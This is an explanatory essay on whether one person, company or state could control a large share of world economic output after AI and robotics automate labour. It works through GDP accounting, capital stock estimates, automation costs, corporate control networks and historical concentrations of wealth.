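# Could a small group control a large share of world economic output?

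## What it means to control a share of world output

Gross world product (GWP) is the value of all the final goods and services that the world produces in a year, or the sum of every country's gross domestic product (GDP). It is about $128 trillion. Hadshar points out in *Extreme power concentration* that no country earns more than about a quarter of it and no company earns as much as 1%. AI has revived the old question of whether one person, company or ruling group could come to control a large share, because AI affects labour, which has done the most to keep output dispersed.

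Producing $128 trillion of goods and services takes the work of billions of people. Nobody can lawfully own those people or mass-produce more of them. Hadshar estimates that about half of world GDP pays for human labour, so someone who bought every company, building and machine on earth would still pay out about half of the proceeds in wages. AI systems and robots could change this, because one party can build and own a robot or a data centre. If such machines did most of the world's work, the half that now goes to workers would go to the machines' owners.

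Economists have argued about versions of this for two centuries. As Krugman recounts, David Ricardo came to think that the machinery of the Industrial Revolution could lower wages even while it raised output. In the long run wages rose, and the usual explanation is that capital and labour complement each other. In their essay *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel compare the two to hammers and hands. When there are too few hands to swing all the hammers, extra hammers are worth less and each pair of hands is worth more. Accumulating capital therefore lowers the return on it, and capital's share of income in rich countries has stayed between 20% and 40%. Trammell and Patel argue that once robots supply the hands, more capital stays useful however much of it there is, and its share of income can rise towards 100%.

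Capital's share of income grows through accumulation only when the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how readily firms swap capital for labour, is above one. Albrecht notes in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* that most estimates fall well below one. But those estimates describe economies in which machines could not do most of what workers did. Albrecht finds it plausible that swapping will get easier once robots can do enough of workers' tasks.

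### Output, value added and capital

GDP counts only final goods and services, the ones that end users buy. In Callen's example from *Gross Domestic Product*, a primer for the International Monetary Fund, bread is the final product and flour is an intermediate input, and the price of the bread already includes the value of the flour. To avoid counting the flour twice, statisticians add up each producer's value added, meaning its sales minus what it buys from other firms. GDP excludes unpaid work, so a loaf that a baker bakes for his own family adds nothing to it.

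The capital stock consists of the machines, buildings, infrastructure and other produced assets in use at one moment, and it is worth several times a year's output. Gross world product (GWP), by contrast, is a flow, measured in dollars per year. Mixing up the two causes much of the confusion about the size of companies.

A hypothetical company, Halden Robotics, sells $1,280 billion of robots a year and pays other firms $640 billion for chips, motors and electricity, so its value added is $640 billion. Halden pays $320 billion of that in wages and sets aside $128 billion for wear on its factories, leaving $192 billion in profit before tax. It pays $32 billion in tax. Investors expect the remaining $160 billion to grow, and they value the company at 32 times that amount.

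| Measure of Halden | Amount | Divided by GWP |
|---|---|---|
| Market value | $5,120 billion | 4% |
| Revenue | $1,280 billion | 1% |
| Value added | $640 billion | 0.5% |
| Profit before tax | $192 billion | 0.15% |

Halden's share of world output is 0.5%. The revenue figure is too high because it includes the chips and motors that other firms made. *How Big Are the Big Multinational Companies?* (De Grauwe and Camerman, 2002) gives the example of steel wire that goes into tyres that go into cars. Adding up the sales of all three companies counts the wire three times. For the same reason, the revenues of all the firms in the world add up to far more than 100% of GWP.

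Market value is also misleading because it is the price of a claim on all of Halden's future profits, while world output is measured per year. Dividing Halden's $5,120 billion market value by yearly world output gives a length of time, about 15 days, rather than a share. If investors paid only 16 times profit, the "4%" would fall to 2% even if the factories made as many robots as before.

Comparing companies' sales with countries' GDP is a common error. Around 2000, critics of globalisation often said that 51 of the world's 100 largest economies were corporations, a count based on that comparison. De Grauwe and Camerman redid the count using value added and found 37 corporations. Their method was crude, as they admit. Value added came to about 25% of sales at five of the largest industrial companies, and they applied that ratio to every industrial firm and a ratio of 35% to every service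 firm. *Are Transnationals Bigger Than Countries?* (2002), from the United Nations trade and development body, UNCTAD, called the sales comparison "conceptually flawed" and counted 29 corporations. Hadshar makes the same error for the largest company, dividing Walmart's revenue of $680 billion by world GDP to get 0.6%. Applying the 35% ratio for service firms gives a share closer to 0.2%, so her claim that no company reaches 1% still holds.

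### Producing, owning, receiving and deciding

Even the right figure measures only what Halden produces. People can control that output in other ways, and they have one kind of control without another more often than everyday talk about "owning the economy" suggests.

Whoever runs a production process counts as the producer. The United Nations' *Production account*, a draft chapter of the manual that national statisticians follow, treats production as an activity that a unit carries out under its own responsibility, control and management. Statisticians therefore credit the robots to Halden, regardless of which workers or machines assembled them.

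Owning means holding title to the assets, usually through shares. Suppose an investor owns 10% of Halden. She has a claim on a tenth of its after-tax profit, which is $16 billion, or 2.5% of the company's value added. She may receive less, because the directors decide how much to pay out as dividends. The tax office owns no shares but receives twice the amount of her claim. Receiving income is therefore different from owning, and it also includes receiving wages, interest and taxes.

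To control something, in the proper sense, is to decide what it does. The old European accounting rules in *Non-financial corporations (S.11)* define control of a company as the ability to determine its general policy, by choosing the directors if necessary. Holding more than half of the votes secures control, but far fewer are often enough, because many shareholders never vote and a small organised minority can then run the company. American arms-export rules, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Foreign ownership and foreign control*, set separate thresholds for ownership and control. Foreigners own a firm when they hold more than 50% of the votes, but officials presume that foreigners control it from 25%, unless one American controls at least as much. Laster (2026), in *How to Evaluate Non Majority Control*, explains that such legal definitions are meant to let the law reach the people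 who really exercise power, whoever the nominal decision-makers may be.

Controlling a share of world output means deciding what the productive assets behind it make and where the products or proceeds go. An actor can have this control without having other claims or powers over that output, and vice versa.

A fund manager is the clearest example of someone who can control assets without owning most of them. In an example from the American rules on foreign investment, reproduced by CustomsMobile, two partners each hold 49% of a partnership, but a third partner with 2% controls the fund because he or she makes every important decision. Owners can also lack control. Amico (2020), in *Threat of concentrated corporate ownership*, recalls that Snap, the company behind Snapchat, offered buyers in its share sale shares with no votes.

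A passive heir has wealth and income but may make no decisions about how they are used. Trammell's essay predicts that after full automation, without strong redistribution, nearly everything would eventually belong to the people who were richest at the time of the change, or to their heirs, and the best AI advisers would choose the investments. Whether such an heir controls anything depends on whether he could overrule the adviser and would ever do so.

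Unlike an heir who owns companies but leaves others to run them, a state planner can direct production without owning any of it. In the 1930s the economists Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner proposed a planning board that would set prices and production targets for a whole economy. Its members could direct every factory in the country while living on a civil servant's salary. Friedrich Hayek replied in 1945 that no board could do the job, because the knowledge it needed was scattered among people on the spot and much of it could not be written down.

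Hayek's reply has long been a reason to doubt that anyone could run a large part of the world economy from one place, even with legal title to it. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that AI weakens it. Their model has a headquarters and two local managers, who might run the cafés of a chain. As long as only the manager can know what the neighbourhood likes to eat, the chain does better if she also owns the ovens: she will put more effort into learning local tastes if she can still profit from them after a quarrel with headquarters. Once software can extract that knowledge from sales records, headquarters can own it too. The case for central ownership then turns on two numbers. The first, λ, is how many times more a manager's extra effort yields when headquarters runs both cafés together. The second, α, is the fraction of the yield from her effort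 that she could get without headquarters. Central ownership is certain to produce more in total when

λ > 1 + 3α.

If a manager on her own could get a fifth of the yield, coordination has to make her effort more than 1.6 times as productive. This result about efficiency shows that Hayek's obstacle was partly due to the technology of his day. It doesn't set an upper limit on the size of the chain or establish how much of the world's local knowledge software will absorb.

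### How small a group and how large a share

A "small group" can be one person, the leadership of a company (a founder, a board, a few senior executives), or the clique that rules a state. Company leaderships now attract most of the attention, including from insiders. Angelo (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expresses deep discomfort*, reports that the head of one leading AI developer is uneasy about how suddenly and accidentally power has become concentrated in his industry.

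Stead and Hobbs observe in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* that heads of state have depended on generals, intelligence chiefs and senior officials who could turn on them, and that company heads have depended on boards and executives. Loyal AI systems could take over much of these people's work, and the group that actually makes decisions could then shrink to a handful.

A country of hundreds of millions of people with conflicting interests is not a small group. If it produced half of GWP, a few people would control that output only if they controlled the country. Countries are still worth considering because they start with far larger shares of GWP than any company.

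Four thresholds are useful for defining a "large share" of world output. At 1%, an actor would produce more than any existing company. At 10%, it would join the United States and China, the only countries that now produce that much. At 50%, it would produce as much as everyone else combined. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) treats this threshold as especially important because, in its simple model, larger economies grow faster, so a country with more than half of world output could stop trading with the others and still outgrow them. Its share would eventually exceed 99%, the fourth threshold, where the rest of the world would hardly matter economically.

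### AGI, doubling times and the four routes

Most arguments that anyone could reach the upper thresholds assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the cognitive work people do at a competitive cost. A system could meet this definition and still be unable to do physical work, so replacing all labour also requires capable robots. Some definitions of AGI include this requirement. Forethought's essay counts the automation of physical work as part of AGI's arrival, and a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, also titled *Extreme power concentration*, defines AGI by its economic effect, as the point at which capital can readily substitute for labour.

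Automation affects shares of world output largely by changing how fast output grows. The most convenient measure of that speed is the doubling time, which is how long a growing quantity takes to double. It equals ln 2, about 0.69, divided by the continuous growth rate. National economies have doubled roughly every 30 years, which corresponds to growth of 2.3% a year.

Suppose a company produces 1% of world output. The ratio of its output to everyone else's must double about 6.6 times for the company to reach half of world output, and another 6.6 times for it to reach 99%. If the company's output doubles every ten years while everyone else's doubles every 30, it reaches half in about a century. If its output doubles every year instead, it passes half in the seventh year and 99% in the fourteenth. These calculations assume that the company can sustain its growth and that others don't stop it.

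There are four routes by which an actor might get there:

- It could buy existing capacity, acquiring shares, factories and land until it owned much of what already produces the world's output.
- It could charge for AI that everyone needs, and so collect a large part of the income from factories and offices that other people own.
- It could build new capacity faster than everyone else, using automated factories and robots to make more of the same, until the old economy was small by comparison.
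- It could take over a state that already commands output through taxes, laws and state-owned firms, and decide how to use that output without buying or building anything.

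## How large world output is and what its capital would cost

The cost of all four routes to a share of gross world product depends on how large that total is and how much capital it takes to produce it. Voronoi's *The $128 Trillion Global Economy* (2026), a ranking based on the October forecasts of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), puts the total for 2026 at $128 trillion, including $32.64 trillion (25.5%) for the United States and $21.55 trillion (16.8%) for China. These figures convert each country's GDP into dollars at market exchange rates, the rates at which people trade currencies.

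World output measured in dollars can change for reasons that have little to do with production. The IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026), published in April, puts it at $118.2 trillion in 2025 and $126.3 trillion in 2026, an increase of 6.9%. Real growth accounts for only 2.6 points of that increase, and higher prices and shifts in exchange rates account for the rest. The October forecasts in the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) assume that most exchange rates, adjusted for inflation, stay where they were in August. If the dollar instead lost a tenth of its value against every other currency, the American share of world output would drop from 25.5% to about 23.5%, even if American production did not fall.

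Purchasing power parity (PPP) avoids this problem by valuing the same goods at the same prices everywhere. The same haircut costs much less in Chengdu than in Chicago, so it adds much less to world output at market exchange rates, but the two count equally at PPP. PPP therefore raises the measured output of poorer countries, where local services are cheap. The IMF's April tables put world output at $222.8 trillion at PPP. *China vs. Estados Unidos* (Orro, 2026) gives PPP figures of $44.5 trillion for China and $32.6 trillion for the United States. Switching from market exchange rates to PPP hardly changes the American figure, because PPP uses American prices as its standard. It more than doubles China's, which implies that a dollar's worth of yuan buys about twice as much in China as a dollar buys in America.

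| | Market exchange rates | PPP |
|---|---|---|
| World output, 2026 | $128 trillion | $223 trillion |
| United States | 25.5% | about 15% |
| China | 16.8% | about 20% |

### Exchange rates or purchasing power

The United States has the largest economy at market exchange rates, and China has the largest at purchasing power parity (PPP). In the autumn of 2026, two economists disagreed about which comparison to use for economic power. In *Economic Size and Economic Power*, a September talk at the European Central Bank, Krugman (2026) discussed how large countries use trade to coerce smaller ones. He compares economies at PPP, mainly because exchange rates are so unstable.

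Frankel (2026), in *Europe, the US, and China*, replied in October that PPP is the right way to compare living standards but not power. If China and the United States both want a naval base on a Pacific island, the islanders will compare the two offers at the current exchange rate, because low prices within China don't benefit them. At current exchange rates, Frankel puts the American economy 47% ahead of China's, and the IMF's October forecasts imply a lead of 51%.

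Frankel also denies that PPP is stable. PPP estimates rest on price surveys that the World Bank's International Comparison Program carries out every three to six years, and statisticians extrapolate between them. Successive surveys have changed the estimate of China's GDP by −40%, +21%, −16% and +5%. Frankel notes that these revisions are substantially larger than the yearly exchange-rate movements that PPP is supposed to avoid.

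His reply deals with the argument from stability. A better argument for PPP is that it comes closer to measuring how much a country can make at home, while exchange rates measure what it can buy from others. A Chinese shipyard, for example, pays its welders in yuan and buys much of its steel at Chinese prices. If it can build a warship for half as many dollars as an American yard, the lower cost doesn't make the ship less dangerous. Krugman (2026), in *Geoeconomics, Part I*, had already conceded in August that none of the usual measures is simply wrong, because they measure different things.

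The choice between exchange rates and PPP can change a company's share of world output by about a factor of two. An American company with value added of $1 trillion produces about 0.8% of the total at exchange rates but only 0.45% at PPP. For a Chinese company with the same value added in dollars, the shares are 0.8% and about 0.9%. PPP is of almost no use for estimating the cost of buying foreign companies, because the buyer has to pay at exchange rates. It is of some use for estimating the cost of building factories, because builders pay local prices for concrete and construction work, though they pay world prices for chips and machine tools.

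### What the capital stock is worth

Estimates of the world's capital stock range from under $200 trillion to more than $600 trillion, mostly because they count different things. The consultancy McKinsey puts the world's real assets at $620 trillion in 2025. That includes real estate, infrastructure, machinery, equipment and intellectual property, whether households, companies or governments own them.

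McKinsey also publishes a much larger figure, nearly $1,800 trillion, for the "global balance sheet". It is the wrong price for the world's capital because it adds financial claims to the real assets behind them. A factory can appear in it three times, as a company's building and machines, as the shares a pension fund owns in the company, and as the pensions the fund owes its members. Every financial asset is somebody else's liability, so the claims cancel out worldwide and leave only the real assets. McKinsey's figure for total wealth should therefore equal its $620 trillion of real assets, but it is $600 trillion. The gap of about 3% is small compared with the effect of including or excluding land.

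Real estate makes up about half of the world's $570 trillion of household wealth, and households own about two-thirds of all real estate, so the world's real estate is worth roughly $430 trillion. Subtracting that from $620 trillion leaves about $190 trillion of infrastructure, machinery and intellectual property, which McKinsey calls productive assets.

Much of the $430 trillion is the price of land. Nobody produces land, and its price mostly reflects how many people want to be in the same place. If land prices doubled, buying everything would cost far more, but the world could produce no more than before. Houses do produce something, which is shelter, and GDP includes its value even when owners live in their houses and pay no rent. An actor would therefore need houses to control a share of all output as GDP measures it, but not if it cared only about industrial or military power.

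The World Bank estimates that produced capital was worth roughly $360 trillion in 2018. This covers buildings, machinery and equipment, plus a fixed percentage for urban land. The Penn World Table, an economic growth data set, includes housing but not land. Its compilers add up each country's past investment, subtract an allowance for wear, and correct for differences in local prices. Because of that correction, their totals are closer to a quantity of capital than to the price a buyer would pay.

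In Forethought's essay on outgrowing the world, Tom Davidson values the world's capital at a round $400 trillion. According to a footnote, he multiplied a world output of about $100 trillion by four, a typical ratio of capital to output. Applied to 2026 output, the same ratio would give $512 trillion of capital. His figure is an assumption, though a reasonable one. Land is perhaps a third of the real assets in McKinsey's estimate, and removing it would leave about $410 trillion of things that people have made.

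| Estimate | Amount | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| McKinsey, real assets, 2025 | $620 trillion | Land, housing, other buildings, infrastructure, machinery, intellectual property |
| World Bank, produced capital, 2018 | about $360 trillion | Buildings, machinery, equipment, an allowance for urban land |
| Forethought, 2025 | $400 trillion | Four times a world output of $100 trillion |
| McKinsey, without real estate, 2025 | about $190 trillion | Infrastructure, machinery, intellectual property |

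A capital stock of $400 trillion equals about 3.1 years of world output at the 2026 level. McKinsey's figure for real assets equals 5.2 years of 2025 output, and its figure for productive assets equals 1.6 years. An actor that lowers its ratio of capital to output needs less capital to produce a given output.

### Market value and replacement cost

Buying an existing company can cost much more than building another set of the same assets. McKinsey reports that the shares of American companies are worth 2.4 times their net assets (what the companies own minus what they owe). In most other countries the ratio is around 1. Economists call this ratio Tobin's Q. They expect it to be near 1 in the long run if competition is perfect, because investors who can build a factory for less than its market value will keep building until the profits shrink.

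If Halden Robotics, the hypothetical company with a market value of $5,120 billion, had the average American ratio of market value to net assets, its net assets would be about $2,130 billion. A rival could in principle build the same factories for less than half the cost of buying Halden. But it would not get Halden's customers or its staff's experience of running the factories, which accountants record poorly or leave out. Part of the premium of market value over net assets may also reflect expected profits that never arrive. McKinsey finds that American profits are twice as large a share of GDP as they were before 2000, and that today's share prices make sense only if profits keep growing faster than the economy.

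A buyer also has to pay for price increases that add no productive capacity. Household wealth grew by $40 trillion in 2025, and McKinsey estimates that only a fifth of that, about $8 trillion, came from new investment after depreciation. Nearly three-fifths came from asset prices rising faster than inflation.

### The cost of buying and the cost of building

If the world's capital stock is worth K, an actor that wants to control a share x of it would pay K·x to buy existing assets at that valuation. For example, half of a $400 trillion stock would cost $200 trillion.

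If it builds instead, everyone else keeps the original K. The actor adds new capital B, and the total grows to K + B. Its share is therefore

x = B / (K + B),

which rearranges to

B = K·x / (1 − x).

To reach a half share by building new capital, an actor would have to match all the capital that everyone else owns, which would cost $400 trillion. Building costs about the same as buying existing capital when the target share is small, but much more when it is large, because each new factory also adds to the world total.

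| Share of the capital stock | Cost of buying | Cost of building | Building cost in years of world investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $4 trillion | $4 trillion | 0.1 |
| 10% | $40 trillion | $44 trillion | 1.4 |
| 50% | $200 trillion | $400 trillion | 12.5 |
| 90% | $360 trillion | $3,600 trillion | 113 |
| 99% | $396 trillion | $39,600 trillion | 1,238 |

The last column depends on how much the world invests, which is roughly a quarter of its output, or about $32 trillion a year. Most of this replaces capital that has worn out or become obsolete. McKinsey's figures imply that only around $8 trillion a year is a net addition to the capital stock.

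Given these figures, building a majority of the world's capital would be hard at anything like today's pace. An actor that received every machine, building and power line the world produced would need a little over nine years to own half, even if everyone else received nothing and let their own capital wear out at 6% a year. More realistically, others would keep investing. If their capital grew by 3% a year, it would reach about $720 trillion after 20 years, and an actor that took that long would have to match that amount. Building a majority share therefore depends on automated production growing much faster than the present economy.

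The cost of building depends more on the target share than on the estimate of K. Raising the target from 50% to 90% multiplies the cost by nine, while using McKinsey's $190 trillion of productive assets instead of $400 trillion cuts every building cost in the table by about half.

The formula also assumes that new capital is exactly as productive as old capital, but automation could make it more productive. American construction sites typically operate for about 40 hours a week and mines for about 46, out of a possible 168, and robots could work more of those hours. A builder that got twice as much output from each dollar of capital would need $200 trillion rather than $400 trillion to match the rest of the world's production, provided that the others kept their old hours. But the 90% target requires a stock ten times as large, which would raise costs per unit because mines would have to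 work much poorer copper ores.

Buying has a different weakness, because the sellers could spend the $200 trillion they receive on new capacity. If they eventually spent all of it that way, the capital stock would grow to $600 trillion and the buyer's share would fall from half to a third. To keep half, the buyer would have to keep buying or start building too.

### What it would cost to replace the world's workers

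Capital on this scale also needs people to operate it, or machines that can do their work. The International Labour Organization estimates that about 3.6 billion people are employed. The cost of replacing them depends on the prices of robots and computing, and on how much computing it takes to do a person's job.

A humanoid robot contains much the same materials as a car, so $30,000 is a plausible price for its body if it is mass-produced. Tesla hopes eventually to sell its Optimus robot for less than $20,000. But advanced humanoids now cost in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars, because companies make few of them and much of the engineering is custom work. They also lack the dexterity for many jobs. The $30,000 figure is therefore a forecast that assumes both mass production and robots dexterous enough for the work, and $300,000 is a sensible pessimistic case.

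A full-time employee works about 2,000 of the 8,760 hours in a year, so a robot that almost never stops can do the work of about four people. At an American wage of $30 an hour, its work is worth about $260,000 a year, which covers the cost of its body in six weeks.

Most of the world's workers earn much less than that. If half of GWP goes to labour, as Hadshar estimates, 3.6 billion workers share $64 trillion. That is about $17,800 each per year, or $9 an hour. At this wage the robot's payback time is about 20 weeks, still very short for industrial equipment.

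Every automated job also needs computing, including physical jobs, because the AI that controls a robot can run in a data centre. A server with eight current AI chips costs about $275,000, and the building, cooling, power equipment and networking bring the total to about $425,000. The server performs roughly 30 quadrillion simple calculations per second. In 2020 the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith estimated that one quadrillion per second is probably enough to match a human brain. On that estimate, the server can match 30 human brains at once, and because it runs day and night, it replaces about 130 full-time employees. If those employees earn $30 an hour, the server pays for itself in about three weeks. At the average world wage, it takes about ten weeks.

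If one robot could replace four workers, replacing all 3.6 billion workers would take 900 million robots and about 28 million servers. The robots would cost $27 trillion and the servers $12 trillion, for a total of $39 trillion. That is about a tenth of a $400 trillion capital stock, a little more than one year of world investment, and less than eight months of workers' pay worldwide. If only half of all jobs needed a robot body, the total would fall to about $25 trillion.

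The quantities are large but not absurd. The world makes more than 90 million cars and trucks a year, so building 900 million robots would mean making as many machines as about a decade of vehicle production, though a robot is much lighter than a car. A working robot draws about one kilowatt and a server about twelve. All the robots and servers together would need about 1,230 gigawatts, around a third of the electricity the world now generates. The $39 trillion does not include the cost of the power stations.

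The cost of computing is much less certain than the cost of robots. Carlsmith's plausible range runs from one hundredth of his central estimate to 100 times that estimate.

| Calculations per second to match one person | Full-time workers per server | Cost of servers | Servers and robots | Share of a $400 trillion capital stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 quadrillion | 13,000 | $0.1 trillion | $27 trillion | 7% |
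| 1 quadrillion | 130 | $12 trillion | $39 trillion | 10% |
| 100 quadrillion | 1.3 | $1,180 trillion | $1,200 trillion | 300% |

At the low end, computing costs almost nothing and robots make up nearly all of the total cost. At the high end, the servers alone would cost about three times as much as all the capital in the world and use more than nine times as much electricity as the world generates.

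Carlsmith estimated how much computing is needed in principle to match the brain's abilities. AI developers could need more, because they may not find software as efficient as the brain. They could also need less, because software already does many tasks with far less computing than a brain would use, and most jobs don't require all of a brain's abilities. The price of running an AI system of a given ability has also been falling quickly. The top of the range is therefore unlikely to describe the cost of automation for long, but the central estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. With ten times the computing, the cost would be about $145 trillion, more than a third of the capital stock.

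Most of world output could be automated for less than the full cost. Many of the 3.6 billion workers are farmers and street traders who produce little because they have little equipment, and a robot with the same equipment would not produce much more. A builder would put machines where they produced the most. Some of that work could also be done by machines that cost less than humanoids. For example, a self-driving van costs less than a van with a robot driving it.

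### What automation would do to human capital

Estimates of the capital stock leave out workers. The World Bank tries to include them by estimating human capital, the value today of what people can expect to earn over the rest of their working lives. It estimates that human capital, which no buyer can acquire, makes up more than 60% of the world's total wealth.

Automation could lower the price of human capital. If robots and servers last five years and electricity costs ten cents per kilowatt-hour, the central estimate for computing puts the cost of robot labour at about $1.15 an hour, before repairs and the owner's profit. The average worker costs about $9 an hour. If machines became plentiful at that price and could do every job as well as people, competition would push wages towards $1.15 an hour, and the world's labour income would fall from $64 trillion a year to about $8 trillion.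 Human capital as the World Bank measures it would lose almost nine-tenths of its value, although people would be as skilled as before.

The cost of a machine hour depends on how much computing a job takes. If a job takes about 20 times the central estimate, a machine hour would cost as much as an hour of the average worker's time, and at a hundred times the estimate it would cost around $37. At that price, machines would replace well-paid Americans before they replaced anyone in a poor country. People would also keep some jobs because customers prefer a human nurse or musician.

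Cheap robots would not lower wages at once. Until there were hundreds of millions of them, their owners could rent them out for nearly as much as a human worker costs, and the gap between $9 and $1.15 would be profit. That profit would attract other manufacturers. As they added robots, rents would fall, and more of the gain would reach customers as lower prices. A single supplier that could shut out competitors could limit production and keep most of the profit.

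## What the largest owners hold, and how far buying and saving could take them

Half of the world's capital stock would cost about $200 trillion at today's valuations, and nobody owns anything close to that.

### The largest companies and fortunes

The largest companies each produce roughly 0.1% to 0.4% of GWP. Walmart sells about $680 billion of goods a year and pays its suppliers about three-quarters of that, which leaves $170 billion, or 0.13% of GWP, as a rough ceiling on its value added. This is below the 0.2% estimated from the standard ratio for service firms. Apple's gross profit in its 2025 financial year was about $195 billion, or 0.16% of that year's GWP. Aramco, the Saudi state oil company, had a larger share in 2022, when oil was expensive. Its profit before tax exceeded $300 billion, about 0.3% of GWP, and its value added was somewhat higher.

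The largest personal fortune is a similar fraction of world wealth. Nairametrics' *Top 10 richest people in the world as of December 2026* (2026), which uses Forbes estimates, puts Elon Musk at $890 billion, Jeff Bezos at $377 billion, and the ten richest people together at $2.8 trillion. If world wealth is $600 trillion, as McKinsey estimated for 2025, Musk has 0.15% of it and all ten have just under 0.5%. UBS (2026) counts more than 3,000 billionaires, who together have $19.7 trillion, or 3.3% of world wealth. The income from a fortune is an even smaller share of world income. If Musk's wealth earned 5% a year, he would receive about $45 billion, or 0.035% of GWP.

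These fortunes depend on the share prices of a few companies. Bloomberg's estimate of Musk's wealth fell from $977 billion earlier in the autumn to $813 billion on 25 November (International Business Times, *10 Richest Men In The World*, 2026). Musk was still running the same companies. The $164 billion loss was larger than the fortune of Jim Walton, the tenth-richest person in Bloomberg's ranking.

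According to the World Inequality Report's *Executive Summary* (2025), the share of world wealth held by the richest 0.001% of people, fewer than 60,000 of them, has risen from almost 4% in 1995 to more than 6% now.

### Fund managers and the 147 firms

Three American fund managers, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, together manage more than $30 trillion, which is about 5% of world wealth and far more than any billionaire owns. Much of it is in index funds, which buy shares in every company on a list in proportion to its size. In 2019 the law professors Lucian Bebchuk and Scott Hirst calculated that the three held about a fifth of the shares of the average company in the S&P 500, a list of large American companies. They cast about a quarter of the votes, because many other shareholders don't vote.

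The money that asset managers invest belongs to savers, who receive the returns and can take it elsewhere. BlackRock's own revenue, which is mostly fees, was about $20 billion in 2024, or less than 0.02% of world output. The managers can influence a large part of American business through their votes, but they have no right to keep its profits.

Fund managers and banks also dominate the results of the best-known attempt to map corporate control worldwide. In *The network of global corporate control*, Vitali, Glattfelder and Battiston (2011) started with a 2007 commercial database of about 37 million people and firms. They picked out 43,060 transnational corporations, meaning companies that held at least 10% of the shares of firms in more than one country. They then traced shareholdings down to every subsidiary and up to every shareholder, producing a network of about 600,000 owners and firms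 with a million ownership links.

To get from ownership to control, they assumed that anyone with more than half of a company's shares controls it completely and that the other shareholders control nothing. Suppose a family owns 60% of a holding company that owns 55% of a carmaker. The family owns only 33% of the carmaker (0.60 × 0.55) but controls all of it. In general, the control of owner i is

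cᵢ = Σⱼ Cᵢⱼvⱼ + Σⱼ Cᵢⱼcⱼ,

where Cᵢⱼ is 1 if i has a majority of company j and 0 if not, and vⱼ is company j's revenue. The first sum adds up the revenue of the companies that i controls directly. The second adds whatever those companies control in turn. Companies that own shares in each other would make this formula count the same revenue repeatedly, so Vitali and her co-authors cut the links that led back to an owner before computing its control.

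"The Network of Global Corporate Control" found that 737 shareholders held 80% of the control over the revenue of all the transnationals. A group of 147 companies held nearly 40%. These 147 belonged to a core whose members owned about three-quarters of one another's shares, and three-quarters of the core's members were financial firms. The results were similar under two other rules for assigning control, one that made control proportional to shares and one that gave extra weight to a shareholder much larger than the rest.

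The usual objection is that many of these financial firms don't direct the companies whose shares they hold. A custodian bank keeps shares for clients, and a fund manager invests for savers. Barclays ranked first when it owned one of the world's largest index-fund businesses, which it later sold to BlackRock. Vitali and colleagues reply that some financial institutions do intervene, and that the top holders could at least do so, by voting or in private talks. But they knew of no study showing whether the core had ever acted as a bloc.

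This reply supports a claim about potential influence, which is weaker than control. The measure also leaves out managers' power over their own companies. Walmart was among the largest companies by revenue but scored zero because it held no shares in other transnationals. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, estimates that multinationals produce a little under a third of GWP, so 40% of their share is about 12% of GWP. Directing that output would require agreement among 147 separate boards.

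### Historical peaks

Some past owners held larger shares of a national economy, and governments broke up or took over the most famous of these holdings.

John D. Rockefeller's Standard Oil refined about 90% of American oil around 1880. But oil was a small part of the economy, and the company's profits of about $80 million a year in the 1900s were less than 0.3% of American output. Including wages, its value added was perhaps 0.5%, about the same as Walmart's share of American GDP today. New oil fields and rivals had already reduced its share of refining when the Supreme Court ordered its break-up in 1911. Rockefeller's own fortune kept growing and reached around $900 million in 1913. That was 0.5% of national wealth, which the Census Bureau estimated at about $188 billion, and Musk has about the same share of American household wealth today. Popular accounts give Rockefeller a share of more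 than 2% because they confuse wealth with output and divide his fortune by one year's GDP.

Britain's East India Company controlled much more output, but it did so by governing territory. By 1820 it ruled or dominated most of India, and the land under its power produced perhaps a tenth of world output at purchasing power parity. The Company took only part of that output in taxes. Parliament ended its monopoly on trade with India in 1813 and with China in 1833, and the British government took over its territories in 1858, after a large rebellion.

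At the end of the Second World War, four family groups (Mitsui, Mitsubishi, Sumitomo and Yasuda) held about a quarter of the capital of all Japanese companies. Each family owned a holding company, which controlled the group's main firms, which controlled further firms. The American occupation authorities dissolved the holding companies and sold their shares to the public. A wealth tax with a top rate of 90% took much of what the families had left.

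### How to control more than one pays for

The Japanese families used a pyramid, which lets an owner control a company with a small part of its capital. A bare majority of the shares in Halden Robotics, the hypothetical company with a market value of $5,120 billion, costs about $2,560 billion. But if a holding company owns that majority, a buyer needs only half of the holding company, which costs $1,280 billion. Adding a second holding company above the first reduces the cost to $640 billion, an eighth of Halden's value. Other investors supply the rest of the money but have no control.

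Shares with unequal votes have a similar effect. If a founder's shares carry ten votes each and everyone else's carry one, the founder needs just over one-eleventh of the shares to outvote all the others. For Halden, that stake would be worth about $465 billion.

A buyer could also borrow half of the $640 billion and put in only $320 billion, a sixteenth of what Halden is worth. At 5%, the interest would be $16 billion a year. Halden makes $160 billion after tax, and the buyer's eighth of that is $20 billion, so if profits fell by just over a fifth, dividends could no longer cover the interest. Samuel Insull, an American electricity magnate of the 1920s, is said to have controlled more than $500 million of assets with about $27 million of equity. His pyramid of holding companies collapsed in the Depression, and in 1935 Congress passed a law against utility pyramids of this kind.

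If Musk could turn his whole fortune into cash, borrow as much again and buy through two layers of holding companies, he would control companies worth about $14 trillion. Halden's market value is eight times its value added, and at that ratio the companies would produce 1.4% of GWP. If he chose companies worth only twice their value added, they would produce 5.6%. So even with this much leverage, the richest person in the world could not buy control of a tenth of world output.

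All the billionaires together might get much further. Half of a $400 trillion capital stock costs $200 trillion, and an eighth of that is $25 trillion, not much more than the $19.7 trillion they have. But they are more than 3,000 people with different interests, and most of their wealth is already in companies that some of them control.

### What limits a buyer

The arithmetic above assumes that buying does not raise prices. In practice, bidders usually pay 20% to 40% more than the market price for a whole company. Shareholders who expect the new owner to make the company more valuable have a reason to refuse a lower price. Large purchases also raise prices across the whole market. The economists Xavier Gabaix and Ralph Koijen estimate that each extra dollar investors put into the American stock market raises its total value by about five dollars. Their estimate comes from ordinary flows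 of money and would not hold exactly for someone trying to buy half the market, but such a buyer would certainly raise prices a lot.

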